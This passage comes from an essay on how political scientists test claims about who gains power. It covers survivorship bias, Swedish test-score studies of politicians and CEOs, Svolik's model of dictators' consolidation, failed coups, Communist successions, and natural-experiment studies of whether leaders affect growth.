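Failures disappear from the record of politics as well. Denrell argued in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003) that people who learn from surviving companies will overrate risky practices, because they can't observe the companies that took the same risks and went bankrupt. Suppose that 1,000 politicians gamble their careers on reaching the top and 1,000 play safe. Fifty gamblers reach the top and 950 lose their careers. Ten of the cautious politicians reach the top, 790 keep a decent post, and 200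 lose their careers. Five in six of those at the top are gamblers, so a reader of political biographies would conclude that gambling is a good strategy. In this example, gambling does make supreme power more likely, but it also ends the careers of 95 per cent of the people who try it.

Where a story stops can have the same effect. The economist Albert Hirschman ended his study of Chilean inflation in 1961, after two years of only 5 and then 10 per cent, and suggested that the country was learning to control it. Geddes added the following decade, and the evidence of learning disappeared. The Soviet Communist Party went nearly four decades after 1953 without another Stalin, but anyone who stops the story in 1938 will wonder, as Patel did, why collective leadership always decays into one-man rule.

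Which losers we should study depends on the claim we are testing. If the claim is that running the party secretariat decided who succeeded Lenin, Nikolai Krestinsky is more useful than Trotsky or Bukharin because he ran it, from 1919 to 1921. He lost the job after he sided with Trotsky in a dispute over trade unions. Molotov then held the main secretary's post for about a year and ended up as Stalin's subordinate. Neither man became dictator, which counts against any claim that the office was enough on its own. However, Lenin was still healthy while Krestinsky held it, and the job had grown by the time Stalin took over.

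For claims about personality, the comparison should include Zinoviev, Kamenev, Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky, and also Felix Dzerzhinsky, who built the secret police and never made a serious bid to lead the party. It should also include provincial secretaries who are now mostly forgotten. If the claim is about who gained power in revolutionary Russia generally, the comparison should include losers from outside the party, such as General Lavr Kornilov, whose troops failed to reach Petrograd in 1917.

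David Collier and James Mahoney argue in *Insights and Pitfalls* that even researchers who don't care about generality should worry about selection bias. That seems right, even for a biographer who only wants to understand Stalin. "Stalin won through patience" is a claim about what would have happened to a less patient Stalin, and patient men who lost are some of the best evidence about that.

Geddes still calls studies of winners ideal for examining how something came about and for suggesting possible causes. She only denies that they can test the theories they suggest. Good process tracing can do a bit more than she allows, since an archive may show that a suspected cause never operated. But finding out how often a trait leads to power also requires counting the people who had the trait and never gained power.

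### Testing a whole country

Swedish records come close to allowing that count. For decades the military tested almost every young man, usually at 18, and researchers can link the results to later careers. The men took these tests before any of them had gained power, so power can't have inflated their scores.

In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) assembled records of more than 200,000 people who ran for municipal or national office between 1982 and 2010, about 50,000 of whom won a seat. For men born from 1951 to 1980, they had a cognitive score and, for those who scored at least average on it, a leadership score from an interview with a psychologist. Both scores rose with rank, from losing candidates, who were a little above average, to elected councillors, and then to mayors and members of parliament. The average mayor scored 0.68 standard deviations above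 other men in cognitive ability, and the average MP scored 0.84 above, higher than about 80 per cent of men.

Politicians also scored well above their own siblings. The gap in cognitive ability between them was 70 per cent as large as the gap between politicians and the population, so family background can't explain most of politicians' advantage over the population. Doctors had the highest cognitive scores, and lawyers and academic social scientists also scored higher than mayors. But the academic economists and political scientists had among the lowest leadership scores. These figures are consistent with Patel's remark that physicists don't run the world, although Swedish mayors are clearly cleverer than average.

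Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, in *Are CEOs born leaders?* (2018), used the same military tests for 1.3 million men, including 26,000 who were chief executives at some point between 2004 and 2010. Among chief executives of companies with assets of at least 1.3 billion dollars, the median was in the top 17 per cent for cognitive ability, and fewer than a fifth were in the top 5 per cent. The psychologists' assessment of traits such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility predicted who became a chief executive better than cognitive ability did. Height predicted it too, but less well than either. If running a company is any guide, this is the reverse of Patel's guess that extreme power might correlate more with height than with abstract reasoning.

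When Adams and colleagues combined the three traits, the median large-company chief executive ranked in the top 5 per cent. But more than 100 times as many managers had a better combination and never got such a job during the seven years. A biography of one chief executive could easily have explained his career by his abilities without mentioning the hundred-odd managers who shared them. Adams and colleagues say the traits appear necessary but not sufficient. "Necessary" is too strong, since half of these chief executives fell outside the top 5 per cent.

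Scores also differed by how people reached the job. Heirs who ran family firms scored lower than other chief executives, presumably because the family had few candidates to choose from. Founders scored 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations below the chief executives of non-family firms, so building an organization apparently didn't take higher test scores than being appointed to run one.

We can use the Swedish results to estimate the correlation roughly, instead of assuming it is 0.5. Sweden has 349 MPs and around seven million adults, or about one MP for every 20,000 adults. If MPs were the 349 most powerful adults, they would average about 4.1 standard deviations above the mean in power, and dividing 0.84 by 4.1 gives a correlation of about 0.2. The true figure may be higher, because the test gives everyone in the top 4 per cent the same score and because MPs are plainly not the 349 most powerful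 Swedes. Dal Bó and colleagues say that people often consider a mayor more influential than an ordinary MP.

Even with a correlation of 0.2, intelligence could noticeably improve a person's chances of power without most rulers being brilliant. Under the same assumptions, a person 2 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence would be about five times as likely as an average person to reach that top group, but the most powerful of 100 million people would have an expected IQ of only about 117.

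It's doubtful whether any of this describes dictators. Dal Bó and colleagues warn against extrapolating from one country, and Sweden has been a stable democracy for a century. Its parties put candidates on lists, voters can punish a party for bad ones, and company boards have time to compare applicants. Someone who wants to become a dictator has to survive people who may arrest or kill him. A dictator may also prefer mediocre subordinates, because able ones are a threat, and the next ruler then comes from a pool he has deliberately weakened.

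The tests may also have missed the traits that matter most. The psychologists were looking for stable young men who would make good officers, and a strong desire to serve in the military could even count against a conscript. Nobody measured how much these 18-year-olds wanted to rule others or what they would have been willing to do to gain power. The reader who replied to Patel assumed that Stalin's possible replacements were "highly driven", a trait the Swedish records don't cover.

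## What comparing many rulers shows

There have been enough dictators to study directly. The Soviet succession happened once, but hundreds of authoritarian rulers since 1946 have seized power, lost it or fought off colleagues who wanted it. If whoever controls appointments usually wins such struggles, or if shared power usually ends up with one person, we should see some sign of it in those cases.

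### What counts as a case

Researchers first have to decide what to count. Some count rulers. Others count regimes, meaning a ruling group and its rules for choosing leaders and policies, so China since 1949 is one case with several rulers. Statistical studies often count each year of a regime separately, so a dictatorship that lasts forty years contributes forty observations, though these are far from independent.

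The main datasets begin in 1946, so they leave out Stalin's rise. This is partly an advantage, because any pattern in them comes from other rulers. But political scientists knew Stalin's story before they built their theories of dictatorship, so his case isn't an independent test of those theories.

Even a failed coup is hard to define. Two widely used lists of failed coups correlate at only about 0.7 across the same dictatorships, and they start from slightly different lists of rulers.

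A broad class has more cases, but they may have little in common. Sékou Touré of Guinea governed through a mass party. When he died in 1984, the army seized power before his colleagues could settle the succession and immediately disbanded the party. Running the party's appointments would have been of very little use there. In the Soviet Union, where the party kept the army under control, it may have been very useful. Averaging the two countries would make the job look mildly useful, which is wrong about both. A narrower class avoids this problem but has fewer cases, and someone with a favourite theory can keep narrowing it until only the cases that fit the theory are left.

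### Why allies let a ruler outgrow them

Dictators have most to fear from the people around them. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 rulers who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders, such as ministers and army officers, removed 205 of them, and popular uprisings removed 32. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) reports that about two-thirds of leadership changes in dictatorships in those years broke official rules or established conventions, and that about a third involved open violence.

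Since insiders remove so many rulers, it is puzzling that they let others take nearly all their power. Svolik, in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, built a model of how this happens. Svolik (2012), in *And Then There Was One!*, a chapter of the book, treats it as the path to *personal dictatorship*, a regime in which one person, rather than a party, junta or court, controls appointments, policy and force. The reasoning goes like this:

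1. A ruler and his allies agree to share power, but no court can enforce the agreement.
2. The ruler can gain at his allies' expense, for example by giving the police to a friend.
3. The allies can punish him only by trying to overthrow him, which may fail.
4. They can't see clearly what he is doing. Perhaps the last police chief really was a drunk.
5. Because a coup is so dangerous, they put up with moves that are merely suspicious.
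6. Each successful move makes a later coup less likely to work, until the allies no longer have a credible threat and the ruler no longer needs to hide anything.

Svolik calls a dictatorship *contested* while the allies can still threaten the ruler and *established* once they can't.

An example with invented numbers shows why sensible allies might wait too long to rebel. Suppose an ally's position is worth 100 to him while power is shared, 45 if he ends up serving a sole ruler, and nothing if he joins a coup that fails. A coup now has a 70 per cent chance of success, so joining one is worth 70. An ally who is certain that the ruler is grabbing power should rebel, since 70 is more than 45. But one who is only half certain should wait, because waiting is worth 100 if the ruler is innocent and at least 45 if he isn't, an average of at least 72.5.

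Now suppose that each successful grab lowers a coup's chance of success by 10 percentage points, and that the ruler has an 80 per cent chance of going unnoticed each time. After three successful grabs, a coup has only a 40 per cent chance of success, and the allies do better to give in. If they rebel whenever they catch him before that, his attempt can end in three ways.

| How it ends | Calculation | Chance |
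|---|---|---|
| He makes all three grabs unnoticed | 0.8³ | 51% |
| His allies catch him and overthrow him | 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8² × 0.2 × 0.5 | 30% |
| His allies catch him, but the coup fails | What remains | 19% |

These rulers all have the same abilities, so only luck determines which one gains sole control and which one ends up in prison, as with the colours in the urn.

*Trajectories of Consolidation*, a dissertation on how dictators amass personal control, objects that the leading explanations make a ruler's rise look like luck and his rivals' negligence, when "dictators play chess, not blackjack". But the model can represent skill as a higher chance of getting away with each power grab. If that chance rises from 80 to 90 per cent, the ruler's chance of completing all three grabs unnoticed rises from 51 to 73 per cent.

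Boix and Svolik (2009), in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, argue that parties and legislatures help a ruler and his allies share power, but only while the allies can credibly threaten to rebel. Regular meetings make it harder for the ruler to hide power grabs. If they cut his chance of hiding each one to 50 per cent, he would complete three unnoticed only one time in eight. Once he is strong enough, he can stop calling the meetings, and Stalin's Politburo did meet less and less in the later 1930s.

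*Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* argues that a power-sharing deal is credible only if the party effectively controls access to political positions. If a general secretary personally decides who gets those positions, the deal is no longer credible.

The weak point of Svolik's model is its reliance on concealment. Putting loyalists in charge of the army or creating a private guard is hard to hide from generals. Stalin expelled Trotsky openly, so his remaining allies seem to have misjudged what they saw rather than failed to see it.

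### Divided groups and their strongest member

Barbara Geddes, who tested the claim about repressing labour, later developed a theory with Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz that depends less on secrecy. Their book, *How Dictatorships Work* (2018), begins with the group that seizes power. They expect the new ruler's inner circle to come from that group, and organized parts of it to have more influence than unorganized ones. One person is likely to dominate if the group is already divided when it takes over, because he can bargain with each faction separately. Ten united allies can demand a lot for their support. But if they form two hostile factions and the ruler needs only one, each will accept less for fear of being left out. Stalin's changing alliances fit this rather well.

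Being the strongest member of a ruling group can be a disadvantage. Gehlbach and colleagues describe a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu and others in which any part of the group can throw out the rest if it has more power than they do, and nobody can commit to not doing so again later.

In a group of four members with power of 3, 4, 5 and 10, the three weakest have 12 between them, enough to remove the strongest. Once he is gone, they are safe from one another. Any two could remove the third, but the weaker of the two would refuse, because his partner would then remove him. None of them would be safe in a trio with the strongest member, who outweighs any two of them, so the three weakest join together to remove him. Acemoglu and his co-authors compare the strongest member to Lavrenty Beria, Stalin's former security chief, whom the other Soviet leaders arrested a few months after Stalin's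 death.

If we add a fifth member with power of 20, to represent Stalin, the whole group becomes stable. The other four have a combined power of 22 and could remove him, but the member with 10 won't help because he would be removed next.

This model holds each person's power fixed. If power could change, the trio of 3, 4 and 5 would be stable only until its strongest member passed 7, the combined power of the other two. He might get there fairly quickly if he also ran the office that hands out jobs.

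To test ideas like these, researchers need a measure of how far one person dominates. *How Dictatorships Work* uses eight indicators. Four concern force: whether the ruler personally controls the security services, has created a guard loyal only to him, promotes officers for loyalty, and arrests or kills officers without trial. The other four concern the party: whether he controls appointments to high office, created the party himself, and picks its executive committee, and whether that committee is missing or merely approves his decisions. A statistical method similar to one used to grade exams with questions of varying difficulty turns the answers into a score from 0 to 1. The score can rise or fall while the same person rules, so researchers can see when power became concentrated.

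### After a failed coup

Political scientists have used this score to study what happens when a coup fails. In a sample covering 139 failed coups and 114 countries between 1946 and 2010, a ruler's score rose by an average of 0.009 in a year without a coup attempt and by 0.06 in a year when he survived one. The main estimate is that the score rose from about 0.37 just before the coup to 0.50 two years later.

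Libya shows how this can work. Muammar Gaddafi and other young officers overthrew the king in 1969 and ruled through a council of twelve. Gaddafi gave up the premiership in 1972 and his last administrative post in 1974, and he seemed to be losing influence. In 1975 some council members and army officers tried to overthrow him and failed. He then cut the council to five and, in 1977, abolished it. The failed coup had exposed his enemies and left them unable to threaten him, and his remaining colleagues had good reason to keep quiet.

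On average, the scores were falling slightly before the coup attempts, so the jump doesn't look like the continuation of a trend. A comparison with a weighted mix of similar regimes also showed a gap of 0.06 after a year. Both results are evidence against the idea that ambitious rulers provoke coups and would have gained power anyway, though Algeria may fit it. Houari Boumédiène was already bypassing his ruling council when Colonel Tahar Zbiri attempted a coup in 1967. Most of the increase was in control over the security forces. Failed assassinations and the outbreak of civil wars had no comparable effect, which fits the explanation, since a lone gunman reveals little about who else in the regime is disloyal. The longer-run effect is weaker and less certain.

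Chance can decide whether a coup succeeds. In Sierra Leone in 1971, a coup had very nearly succeeded and President Siaka Stevens was in hiding when the army's third-in-command denounced it on the radio. Other officers then arrested its leader. Within about a month, Stevens had brought in Guinean troops, removed officers from the ethnic group he distrusted, and obtained a new constitution that gave him much more power. He kept his job largely through luck, but his actions afterward were typical of rulers in his position.

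None of this explains Stalin's rise, because nobody attempted a coup against him in the 1920s. Assassinations don't usually seem to lead to mass arrests, but Stalin used the 1934 murder of the Leningrad party chief Sergei Kirov as a pretext for them, so even a correct average can be a poor guide to one ruler.

A more recent analysis of 2,515 regime-years suggests another reason why powerful colleagues do nothing. The military attempted fewer coups when the party elite was strong, and party leaders attempted fewer when the military was strong. Each may have been waiting for the other to take the risk. Party leaders were more likely to act where the army relied heavily on armoured vehicles, which make a quick coup harder, and this supports that explanation. Each group might also have feared that the other would side with the ruler, and the data can't fully separate the two explanations.

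### Eight Communist successions

Other Communist parties are the most natural comparison for Stalin's because they had similar offices. The table covers eight successions after the death of a party's dominant leader but omits others, such as those after Klement Gottwald in Czechoslovakia and Leonid Brezhnev in the Soviet Union.

| Leader who died | Who ran the party apparatus | Who won | Did personal dictatorship follow? |
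|---|---|---|---|
| Lenin, Soviet Union, 1924 | Stalin | Stalin | Yes |
| Stalin, Soviet Union, 1953 | Georgy Malenkov for nine days, then Nikita Khrushchev | Khrushchev | No, his colleagues removed him in 1964 |
| Gheorghe Gheorghiu-Dej, Romania, 1965 | Nicolae Ceaușescu | Ceaușescu | Yes, within about a decade |
| Ho Chi Minh, Vietnam, 1969 | Le Duan | Le Duan | No, though he was dominant |
| Mao Zedong, China, 1976 | Hua Guofeng, formally | Deng Xiaoping | No, he shared power with other party elders |
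| Tito, Yugoslavia, 1980 | Separate parties in each republic | Nobody | No |
| Enver Hoxha, Albania, 1985 | Ramiz Alia | Alia | Doubtful, and the regime soon collapsed |
| Kim Il-sung, North Korea, 1994 | Kim Jong-il | Kim Jong-il | Yes, it continued |

In seven of these successions somebody ran the apparatus from the centre, and in six that person won. But three of the six were hardly contests. Le Duan had been running the party since 1960, Hoxha had chosen Alia, and Kim Il-sung had spent two decades preparing his son. An heir may control the apparatus because he is already expected to win, so his control may not explain his victory. Without those three cases, the person running the apparatus won three times out of four.

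Personal dictatorship followed in only three of the eight cases, which counts against Patel's suspicion that collective leadership always decays into one-man rule. The table does give some support to the claim that running the apparatus helps a contender win.

A ruler may be easier to restrain where there is an established group of senior figures. PRI (2022), an American public radio organization, summarizes research on China's three leadership transitions after Mao. The researchers argue that an old guard with its own experience and loyal followers can restrain a ruler if its members trust each other enough to act together. They say China's power-sharing arrangement lasted more than three decades. North Korea also fits this argument, because Kim Il-sung had destroyed the rival factions long before he died. The Soviet Union in 1953 fits less well, because Stalin had killed most of the old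 guard but the men he promoted in their place still restrained one another.

Ceaușescu's career probably fits Svolik's model most closely. He started as one member of a collective leadership, became head of state as well as party leader in 1967, and created a stronger presidency for himself in 1974.

### Judgements made after the result

The people who fill in such tables know who won, and they could defend a score of five, six or seven out of seven. The score falls from six to five if we count whoever ran the Soviet party on the day Stalin died, because that was Malenkov, who lost. Deng's ally Hu Yaobang took over the department that handled senior party appointments in late 1977, a year before Deng prevailed over Hua. If we count that as control of the apparatus and keep Khrushchev, the score is seven.

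Hindsight can bias large datasets too. One comparison puts average economic growth at 2.31 per cent a year in autocracies with working institutions and 1.37 per cent in personalist ones. Over fifty years, one percentage point of extra annual growth makes a country about 64 per cent richer. But if researchers are more likely to call a ruler a personal dictator when they know that he ruined his country, some of that gap comes from how they classified rulers.

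The eight indicators reduce this danger because they cover fairly specific facts, such as whether a ruler created his own guard, which doesn't depend much on how his career ended. Whether a committee merely approved his decisions is more a matter of opinion. Researchers could do better by fixing the date and the questions in advance and using only sources written before the outcome. They would probably have given Gaddafi a rather low score in 1974, which would make the later jump more informative.

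### Regimes that copied one another

A harder problem is that the Communist cases aren't independent. The other parties copied the post Stalin held, and Soviet leaders often had a say in who filled it, so all these cases may count as only one.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. If every pair of *n* cases has the same correlation *r*, then for estimating an average they are worth only this many independent cases:

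effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If the correlation between cases is 0.5, eight cases give about as much information as 1.8 independent ones. A hundred give as much as just under 2, so adding more cases this correlated hardly helps.

Knowledge of earlier rulers can also make cases less alike. In 1980 Deng criticized the concentration of power in one person's hands and leaders serving for life. China's leaders had seen what Stalin and Mao did, and some of them wanted to avoid a repetition. Lenin's successors knew plenty about Napoleon, but they had never seen a general secretary become a dictator. The restraint of China's leaders is therefore weaker evidence about what happens when nobody has been warned.

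When the regimes being compared share an origin, the best remedy is to look at regimes that don't. Mexico's ruling party held power for most of the twentieth century, and for decades its presidents had enormous influence over appointments. But each had to leave after six years, and none became a permanent personal dictator. This suggests that control of appointments leads to personal dictatorship only when the person who has that control can stay in office. The study of failed coups also helps, because it covers juntas and one-party states on several continents and compares many rulers with how they ruled earlier.

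### Mill's methods and Skocpol's revolutions

People who compare only a few cases often rely on two rules from the philosopher John Stuart Mill. In the *method of agreement*, we look for the one relevant thing that cases with the same outcome share. In the *method of difference*, we compare two cases that had different outcomes but were alike in every relevant way except one, and we attribute the different outcomes to that exception.

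In *States and Social Revolutions* (1979), the sociologist Theda Skocpol argued that the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions happened in very different societies but shared two causes: a state that broke down under pressure from foreign rivals, and peasants who were able to revolt together. She then compared them with cases in which no such revolution succeeded. In 1905, for example, Russia had rebellious peasants, but its war with Japan ended in time for the army to return and crush the revolt, whereas in 1917 the army collapsed.

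Mill's methods soon run into trouble when applied to the Communist successions. Stalin, Ceaușescu and Kim Jong-il all ran the party apparatus and all became personal dictators, so the method of agreement points to control of the apparatus as the cause. But Khrushchev and Le Duan also ran it and did not become dictators. Perhaps control of the apparatus produces a dictator only where no old guard can resist, a combined cause of the kind Lieberson thought such comparisons would miss. The method of difference would compare Stalin with Khrushchev, but their situations differed in dozens of ways. For example, Khrushchev's colleagues had lived through the terror. Mill himself warned that his methods would not work in politics, where many causes act at once.

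Chance makes such comparisons even less reliable. In the invented example of the three grabs, 70 per cent of rulers survive and 30 per cent fall, although all of them are identical. If we pick two at random, there is a 42 per cent chance (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) that one survived and the other fell. Someone using the method of difference would then attribute the survivor's success to whatever happened to distinguish him, such as a moustache.

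Skocpol's defenders can reply that, besides comparing cases, she traced how each state broke down and limited her claim to old agrarian monarchies that had never been colonies. But Geddes pointed to Latin America, where several countries lost wars without having a revolution, while others had revolutions without losing a war. If Skocpol's claim doesn't apply there, it covers very few cases, and the argument depends mostly on detailed evidence from inside each of them. Students of dictators are in a better position because with 200 rulers like those in the invented example, about 140 would survive, and nobody would need to explain the difference between any two of them.

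## How accidental deaths and repeated trials show whether individuals matter

Stalin and Khrushchev differed in so many ways that nobody can attribute their different fates to any one difference. This is less of a problem when a country loses its leader by chance. If a plane crash kills a president, the crash usually has nothing to do with how the economy was doing, so a lasting change in the economy afterwards is some evidence that it mattered who was president. Economists call this a natural experiment. An ordinary change of leader is harder to learn from because it often has causes that also affect the country. Voters throw out governments in recessions, for example, and slow growth makes coups more likely. In these studies the accident makes the comparison fair, even though Carr thought that accidents teach no lessons.

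### Fifty-seven deaths in office

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, assembled records of 1,108 national leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. Not counting those killed during coups, 105 died in office. They excluded 28 assassinations because political trouble might both provoke an assassin and slow the economy. The other 77 leaders died of natural causes, most often heart disease, or in accidents such as air crashes. Jones and Olken had enough data on 57 of these leaders to compare economic growth per person in the five years before the death with growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death.

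Growth changed dramatically after some of the deaths. In China, it averaged 1.7 per cent a year under Mao and 5.9 per cent afterwards. In Mozambique, average growth rose from −7.7 to 2.4 per cent after the death of Samora Machel, who had nationalized all private land. But in many of the 57 cases, growth seems to have changed little.

Growth also changes a lot when no leader dies. In these countries its standard deviation from year to year was about 6 percentage points. If leaders made no difference and each year were independent, the change from one five-year average to the next would still have a standard deviation of

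√(2 × 6² / 5) ≈ 3.8 points

So the test is whether growth changed by more than this around the deaths. Jones and Olken found that the variance of the changes was 31 per cent larger than it should have been if leaders didn't matter. If differences between leaders caused the excess, we can work out how large those differences are:

√(0.31 × 6² / 5) ≈ 1.5 points

A leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, which would make a country 16 per cent richer after a decade than it would be under an average leader.

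The effect was larger in autocracies, at 2.1 points, and undetectable in democracies. Among autocrats, it was strong only in countries without political parties and absent in the rest. This makes the result hard to apply to Stalin, who ruled through a party, although by the late 1930s the party could hardly restrain him. These subgroups are small, and Mao also had a party.

On average, growth fell by only 0.1 points when a leader died, which makes sense if the next leader was as likely to be better as worse. How long the leader had ruled didn't predict the change in growth, even among autocrats. If power steadily ruined its holders' judgement, as people often infer from Stalin, we might expect countries to do better after losing someone who had ruled for decades. But growth is a poor measure of paranoia or cruelty, so this is only weak evidence about what power does to people.

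The timing of the deaths does seem to have been random. Growth didn't predict when leaders would die, and Jones and Olken found no unusual changes in growth when they pretended that each death had happened five or six years earlier. Their main results also held up when they left out heart attacks and air crashes, the deaths that attract the most conspiracy theories.

The test measured the difference between a leader and the person who actually took over. This bears on the dispute about substitution, because the test would find no effect if replacements did much the same things as the people they replaced. The estimate of 1.5 points assumes that the quality of successive leaders is uncorrelated. If the correlation were 0.5, the same data would imply an effect of about 2.1 points.

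### Assassins who hit and assassins who missed

Jones and Olken returned to the assassinations in *Hit or Miss?* (2009). Assassins don't choose their targets at random, but once a gun is fired or a bomb goes off, whether the leader dies depends largely on luck. In November 1939 Hitler left a Munich beer hall thirteen minutes before a bomb exploded near where he had been speaking. Jones and Olken therefore compared leaders who died in an attack with leaders who survived one, rather than comparing countries that had an assassination with peaceful ones.

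They found 298 attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004. The attackers used their weapons in 251 of these and killed the leader in 59 of those 251, just under a quarter. Countries were about 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat was assassinated than after an attempt on an autocrat failed. Killing a democratic leader had no comparable effect.

This compares rulers who died with rulers who survived, so the gap might arise partly because survivors crack down on their opponents. But the research on failed coups found that failed assassinations don't usually seem to increase a ruler's personal control, so the deaths themselves probably explain most of the gap.

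The result makes Kotkin's claim about an assassination of Stalin in 1928 more plausible, since it shows that killing an autocrat can change what a regime does next, but it can't support a probability as low as "near zero" for collectivization. Thirteen percentage points is a large effect for one assassination, but in most of these regimes the ruler's death didn't cause a transition to democracy.

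### Shuffling the leaders

A skeptic could object that growth always varies, so some leaders will look good and others bad even in a country where leaders have no effect. *Leadership or luck?* (Berry and Fowler, 2021) presents a test for this that doesn't depend on leaders dying.

In an invented country, Anna governs for two years, with growth of 6 per cent in each, and Boris then governs for three, with growth of 1 per cent in each. Who was in office accounts for all the variation in growth. Suppose we keep each year's growth the same but falsely record Boris as governing for the first three years and Anna for the last two. Who was in office still appears to account for 44 per cent of the variation, because good years come together and so do bad ones.

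Berry and Fowler tested real leaders by shuffling their order within each country while keeping the length of each leader's time in office. They did this a thousand times, measuring how much of the variation the shuffled leaders seemed to explain and how often a shuffled order fitted the data better than the true one. In large American cities, knowing who was mayor appeared to explain 60.8 per cent of the variation in employment growth, but the shuffled mayors appeared to explain 60.6 per cent. The first figure alone would have made mayors seem far more important than the comparison suggests.

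National leaders did better. These are the results for economic growth from 1876 to 2010.

| Countries | Variation the real leaders seem to explain | Average for shuffled leaders | Shuffles that beat the real order |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27.5% | 24.4% | 0.3% |
| Always autocracies (29) | 17.6% | 14.9% | 5.3% |
| Changed between the two (89) | 27.8% | 24.0% | 0.6% |
| Always democracies (35) | 38.9% | 39.1% | 50.6% |

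Democracies have the highest figure in the first column but show no sign of a real effect. They change leaders often, and having more leaders makes it easier to fit changes in growth by chance.

Berry and Fowler estimate that leaders account for about 24 per cent of the variation in growth within countries, and that a leader one standard deviation above average adds 1.5 points a year, almost exactly what Jones and Olken found. Berry and Fowler's description of their simulations suggests that the 24 per cent is a share of the standard deviation. Statisticians usually measure variation by the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. If growth has a standard deviation of 6 points, an effect of 1.5 points is a quarter of the standard deviation but only about 6 per cent of the variance. If this reading is right, more than nine tenths of the variance in growth has nothing to do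 with who is in charge.

They also criticize the use of sudden deaths, because an unexpected death might disrupt a country for a while and change its growth even if all leaders were equally good. Jones and Olken partly answered this in advance by leaving out the first year or two after the death, which made little difference to their results. Growth also rose slightly after autocrats died, whereas disruption should have lowered it.

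The shuffling test has a different weakness. Leaders are more likely to lose office after bad years, which could create a link between leaders and growth even if leaders had no effect on it. In simulations with a realistic amount of this, the test wrongly detected an effect 5.5 per cent of the time, barely more than the 5 per cent it is designed to allow. Since one method is vulnerable to disruption and the other to the removal of unlucky leaders, their agreement is more convincing than either result alone.

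Both methods measure differences among the people who actually reach the top, so finding no effect doesn't mean that anyone could do the job. Berry and Fowler found hardly any evidence that chief executives affect their companies' results, with a significant effect on only one of nine measures, cash holdings. If boards choose from a pool of similarly able managers, as the Swedish test scores suggest, replacing one with another may make little difference, even though someone picked at random might do disastrously. Elections could also produce similar leaders in democracies, so we can't tell from the test whether democratic leaders have little influence or are too alike for their influence to show.

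### Which leaders mattered

Even if leaders matter on average, it is hard to tell which ones mattered. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) approach this question much as education researchers study which teachers raise test scores. A president may have a good year because the price of copper rose, just as a teacher may have one because of a good class.

In their simulations, leaders' contributions to growth have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, lasting differences between countries one of 1 point, and each year's luck one of 5 points. Over several years the luck partly cancels out. Suppose a leader's country grows faster than the rest of its region, and we know nothing about how it did under anyone else. The best estimate of the leader's contribution is then

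extra growth × 1.5² / (1.5² + 1² + 5² / years in office)

The table applies this to leaders whose countries grew 5 points a year faster than their regions, which is an extraordinary record.

| Years in office | Best estimate of the leader's contribution | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 points | −1.7 to 3.7 |
| 5 | 1.4 points | −1.2 to 3.9 |
| 10 | 2.0 points | −0.4 to 4.3 |
| 20 | 2.5 points | 0.4 to 4.6 |

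After ten years of this, we still couldn't rule out that the leader had contributed nothing. For a leader who served five years, the average growth rate typically differs from the leader's true contribution by about 2.4 percentage points. If we assumed that every leader contributed nothing, we would typically be off by only 1.5 points, so we would do better to ignore the growth figures.

Easterly and Pennings use a fuller version that also accounts for growth under the country's other leaders. Of the 650 leaders who served at least three years, only about 45 had contributions to growth that they could distinguish from zero. Seretse Khama of Botswana had the largest positive contribution, which fits his reputation. The most significant negative contribution belonged to Raoul Cédras, a largely forgotten general whose coup in Haiti brought crippling foreign sanctions.

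Their results on democracy differ somewhat from those of the other studies. They too found larger underlying differences among autocrats, but growth in autocracies is also noisier, so autocrats were no more likely than democratic leaders to be among the 45. The published version, *Leader value added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2025), calculates the uncertainty differently and softens this slightly, describing leaders of non-democracies as "not much more likely" to stand out. Leaders could well matter more in autocracies even though it is no easier to identify which ones did.

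So a dictator's economic record is poor evidence about that dictator, and an argument from a single boom rests mostly on noise. Some of a ruler's other actions can be traced to him directly. Historians know that Stalin ordered the deportation of the kulaks because they can read the orders, though it is still hard to work out what another Bolshevik would have ordered.

### Kings whose parents were related

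Growth figures don't go back very far, and they don't show what made a leader good or bad. Hereditary monarchy helps with both problems, because a king inherited his throne regardless of his ability to rule. In *History's Masters*, Ottinger and Voigtländer (2025) studied European monarchs from the tenth to the eighteenth century and asked whether more capable rulers had more successful states.

Ottinger and Voigtländer explain in *Supplement to History's Masters* that the 13 states they cover come from work Frederick Adams Woods published in 1913. Woods also graded the rulers' abilities, but he knew how each reign had turned out and may have judged a king able because the kingdom flourished.

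The solution relies on inbreeding. Most people carry harmful genetic variants that do damage only when a child inherits the same one from both parents. This is more likely when the parents are related, and European dynasties married their relatives for centuries. We can calculate how inbred a king was from his family tree, without knowing anything about his reign. If inbred kings were less able on average and their states did worse, the kings' lower ability is a plausible explanation.

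For example, suppose that heavy inbreeding lowered rulers' ability by 0.5 standard deviations and their states' performance by 0.35. If inbreeding harmed the state only by making the ruler less able, one more standard deviation of ability would raise performance by 0.35 / 0.5, or 0.7 standard deviations. The first two numbers are invented, but the result matches the estimate in an earlier version of the study. That version covered 331 monarchs and used a subjective measure of performance, according to NBER's summary of it, *Do Leaders Matter?*, which has the same title as Jones and Olken's paper. The published version also finds an effect on states' borders, which are harder to misjudge in hindsight.

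The method is most open to attack where it assumes that inbreeding affected a state only through its ruler's ability. Dynasties often married cousins to keep territories together, and a larger territory could affect a state's fortunes whoever ruled it. The measure partly avoids this problem because it includes inbreeding from earlier generations, which a king's parents hadn't planned. A harder problem is that inbreeding harms the body as well as the mind. Charles II of Spain, a famously inbred Habsburg, died childless in 1700, and the European powers fought over his throne for more than a decade. His ability had little to do with that war. It would still show that one individual mattered, but not that clever kings ruled better.

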